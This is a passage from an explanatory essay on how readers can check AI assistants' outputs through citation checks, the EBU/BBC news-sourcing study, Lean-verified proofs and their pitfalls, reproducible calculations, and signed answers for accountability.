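| Does the source exist? | Look it up | Yes |
| Does the source say this? | Match exact quotations, and judge paraphrases with some errors | Yes |
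| Is the source right? | Find retractions and conflicting reports, but not settle the matter | No |

Citations that fail the first check, because the cited paper doesn't exist, have become more common even in scientific journals. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. The share of all references that are invented must be much smaller, since these figures count papers. Journals could catch most invented references automatically by looking each one up before publication.

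The second check is harder. Software can search the source for any words the assistant quotes, but this doesn't work for paraphrases. Suppose the agency had written "a resident says the bridge has collapsed" and the assistant replied that the agency had confirmed the collapse. The topic, the place and most of the words match, but the agency only reported the resident's claim. An AI model can often detect this error, but it can also make the same mistake.

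*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the largest test of how assistants handle news sources. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, had professional journalists help assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, some of which attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it.

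Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%, and together those three averaged about 17% if all four gave the same number of answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, to 37% in the later round.

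The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, which could have made their journalists stricter. The assistants have also changed a lot since 2025, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error they make than to how often they make them now. The study also shows why a link below an answer isn't enough, since a reader who doesn't open it may blame a broadcaster for a claim it never made.

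A citation can pass the first two checks and still fail the third. A test reproduced by the AI Incident Database used questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-4o model, cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The papers existed, and the chatbot may have summarised them correctly. Software could have caught these cases by checking the citations against a list of retractions, but it would have missed a mistaken paper that nobody had retracted yet. A retraction is also a person's judgement that a paper is unreliable, sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether its conclusion is true.

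### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is a certificate that can show a statement is true, because a reader can check it without trusting its author. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement is established, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

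On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It posted them in its own public repository, so their origin was never in doubt. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. If the company had signed all 722 files, the signatures on the three withdrawn manuscripts would have been as valid as the rest.

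About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. That is only weak statistical evidence in Lean's favour, since more than half of the papers had no code and all three were withdrawn because of the same mistake. A better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel would reject a step that relied on the wrong sign.

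Lean checks only the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. The more dangerous mistake is to write a statement weaker than intended, because Lean can then accept a correct proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

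A milder problem affected about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that had Lean code. Their code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper's claimed main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline result in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

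An expert can check a two-line statement in a minute, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

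The proof can also change in translation between prose and Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. It also proves that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. A correct formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts are enough to establish that the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to learn from the written argument, or build on one of its steps, still has to check it separately.

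The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean accepted it because of a bug. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted it, because the version used was a week old and contained a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of learning the cause.

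*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that its checking rules are consistent if set theory is. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. A false proof would now have to pass several checkers with different code, which is a much stronger safeguard than one company's signature.

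### Calculations that anyone can repeat

Reproducible calculations also let readers check a result without trusting its author. Suppose an assistant gives the river's average level last month as 2.4 metres, and attaches the daily readings and the program it used. A reader can run the program again and see whether the answer is 2.4. Some results are even easier to check. If a model outputs two proposed factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them and compare the product with that number.

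To reproduce a result exactly, the reader needs the same data and program, and sometimes the same order of arithmetic. Even then, rerunning the program shows only that it gives this result for these data. If the program contains a mistake, such as leaving out the last day of the month, the rerun will repeat it, though a reader can look for mistakes in the code.

A proof of inference also belongs in this group. It establishes that a particular model produced a particular reply, but not that the reply gave the driver correct information about the bridge.

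Neither method can settle most claims about events, because someone first has to observe the events. Lean could check the argument "if the river stood at 4 metres and the road lies at 3 metres, the road was under water". The conclusion is certain if both measurements are right, but Lean cannot check the measurements. Rerunning a program on false readings will likewise produce the same wrong average every time.

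Even so, software can check parts of many answers about events, such as whether the casualty figures in a report add up, whether a chart matches its table, or whether a percentage follows from the numbers beside it. If an assistant separated these checkable parts from its observations, readers would have to take fewer claims on trust.

### Uses for signed answers

Signed answers are most directly useful for accountability. If an assistant tells a homeowner that her insurance covers floods and the insurer disagrees, she can show a court exactly what she asked and what the provider's system replied. If the provider signs every answer it sends, it can also challenge a fabricated screenshot that lacks a signature.

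Signed records also make audits more useful. A hospital could store every answer its assistant gives and have doctors review a random sample to estimate how often the assistant was wrong. The signatures would reveal if anyone had rewritten the bad answers before the review. Detecting deleted answers would also require linking the records, as in Haber and Stornetta's timestamp chain.

Proving which model answered can be worthwhile because readers can infer little about one model's accuracy from another's error rate. In the EBU study, Gemini had serious sourcing problems at least about three times as often as any of its rivals. A service that advertised one assistant and secretly used another could therefore give its customers much less reliable answers. Users who know which model they are getting can use its track record to judge how far to trust it, as readers do with a news agency.

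A research finding about a model can be false if the service used in the study supplied a different one. *AEX* cites an audit that found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, used in 187 academic papers. A paper's claim that a certain model answered 80% of medical questions correctly may be wrong if another model produced the answers. Checking that claim therefore includes establishing which model the answers came from.

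Readers can also use signed text to catch an altered quotation, such as one in which an assistant drops the "not" from the agency's correction. They have to look up the signed original, but they can then see within seconds that the mistake isn't the agency's.
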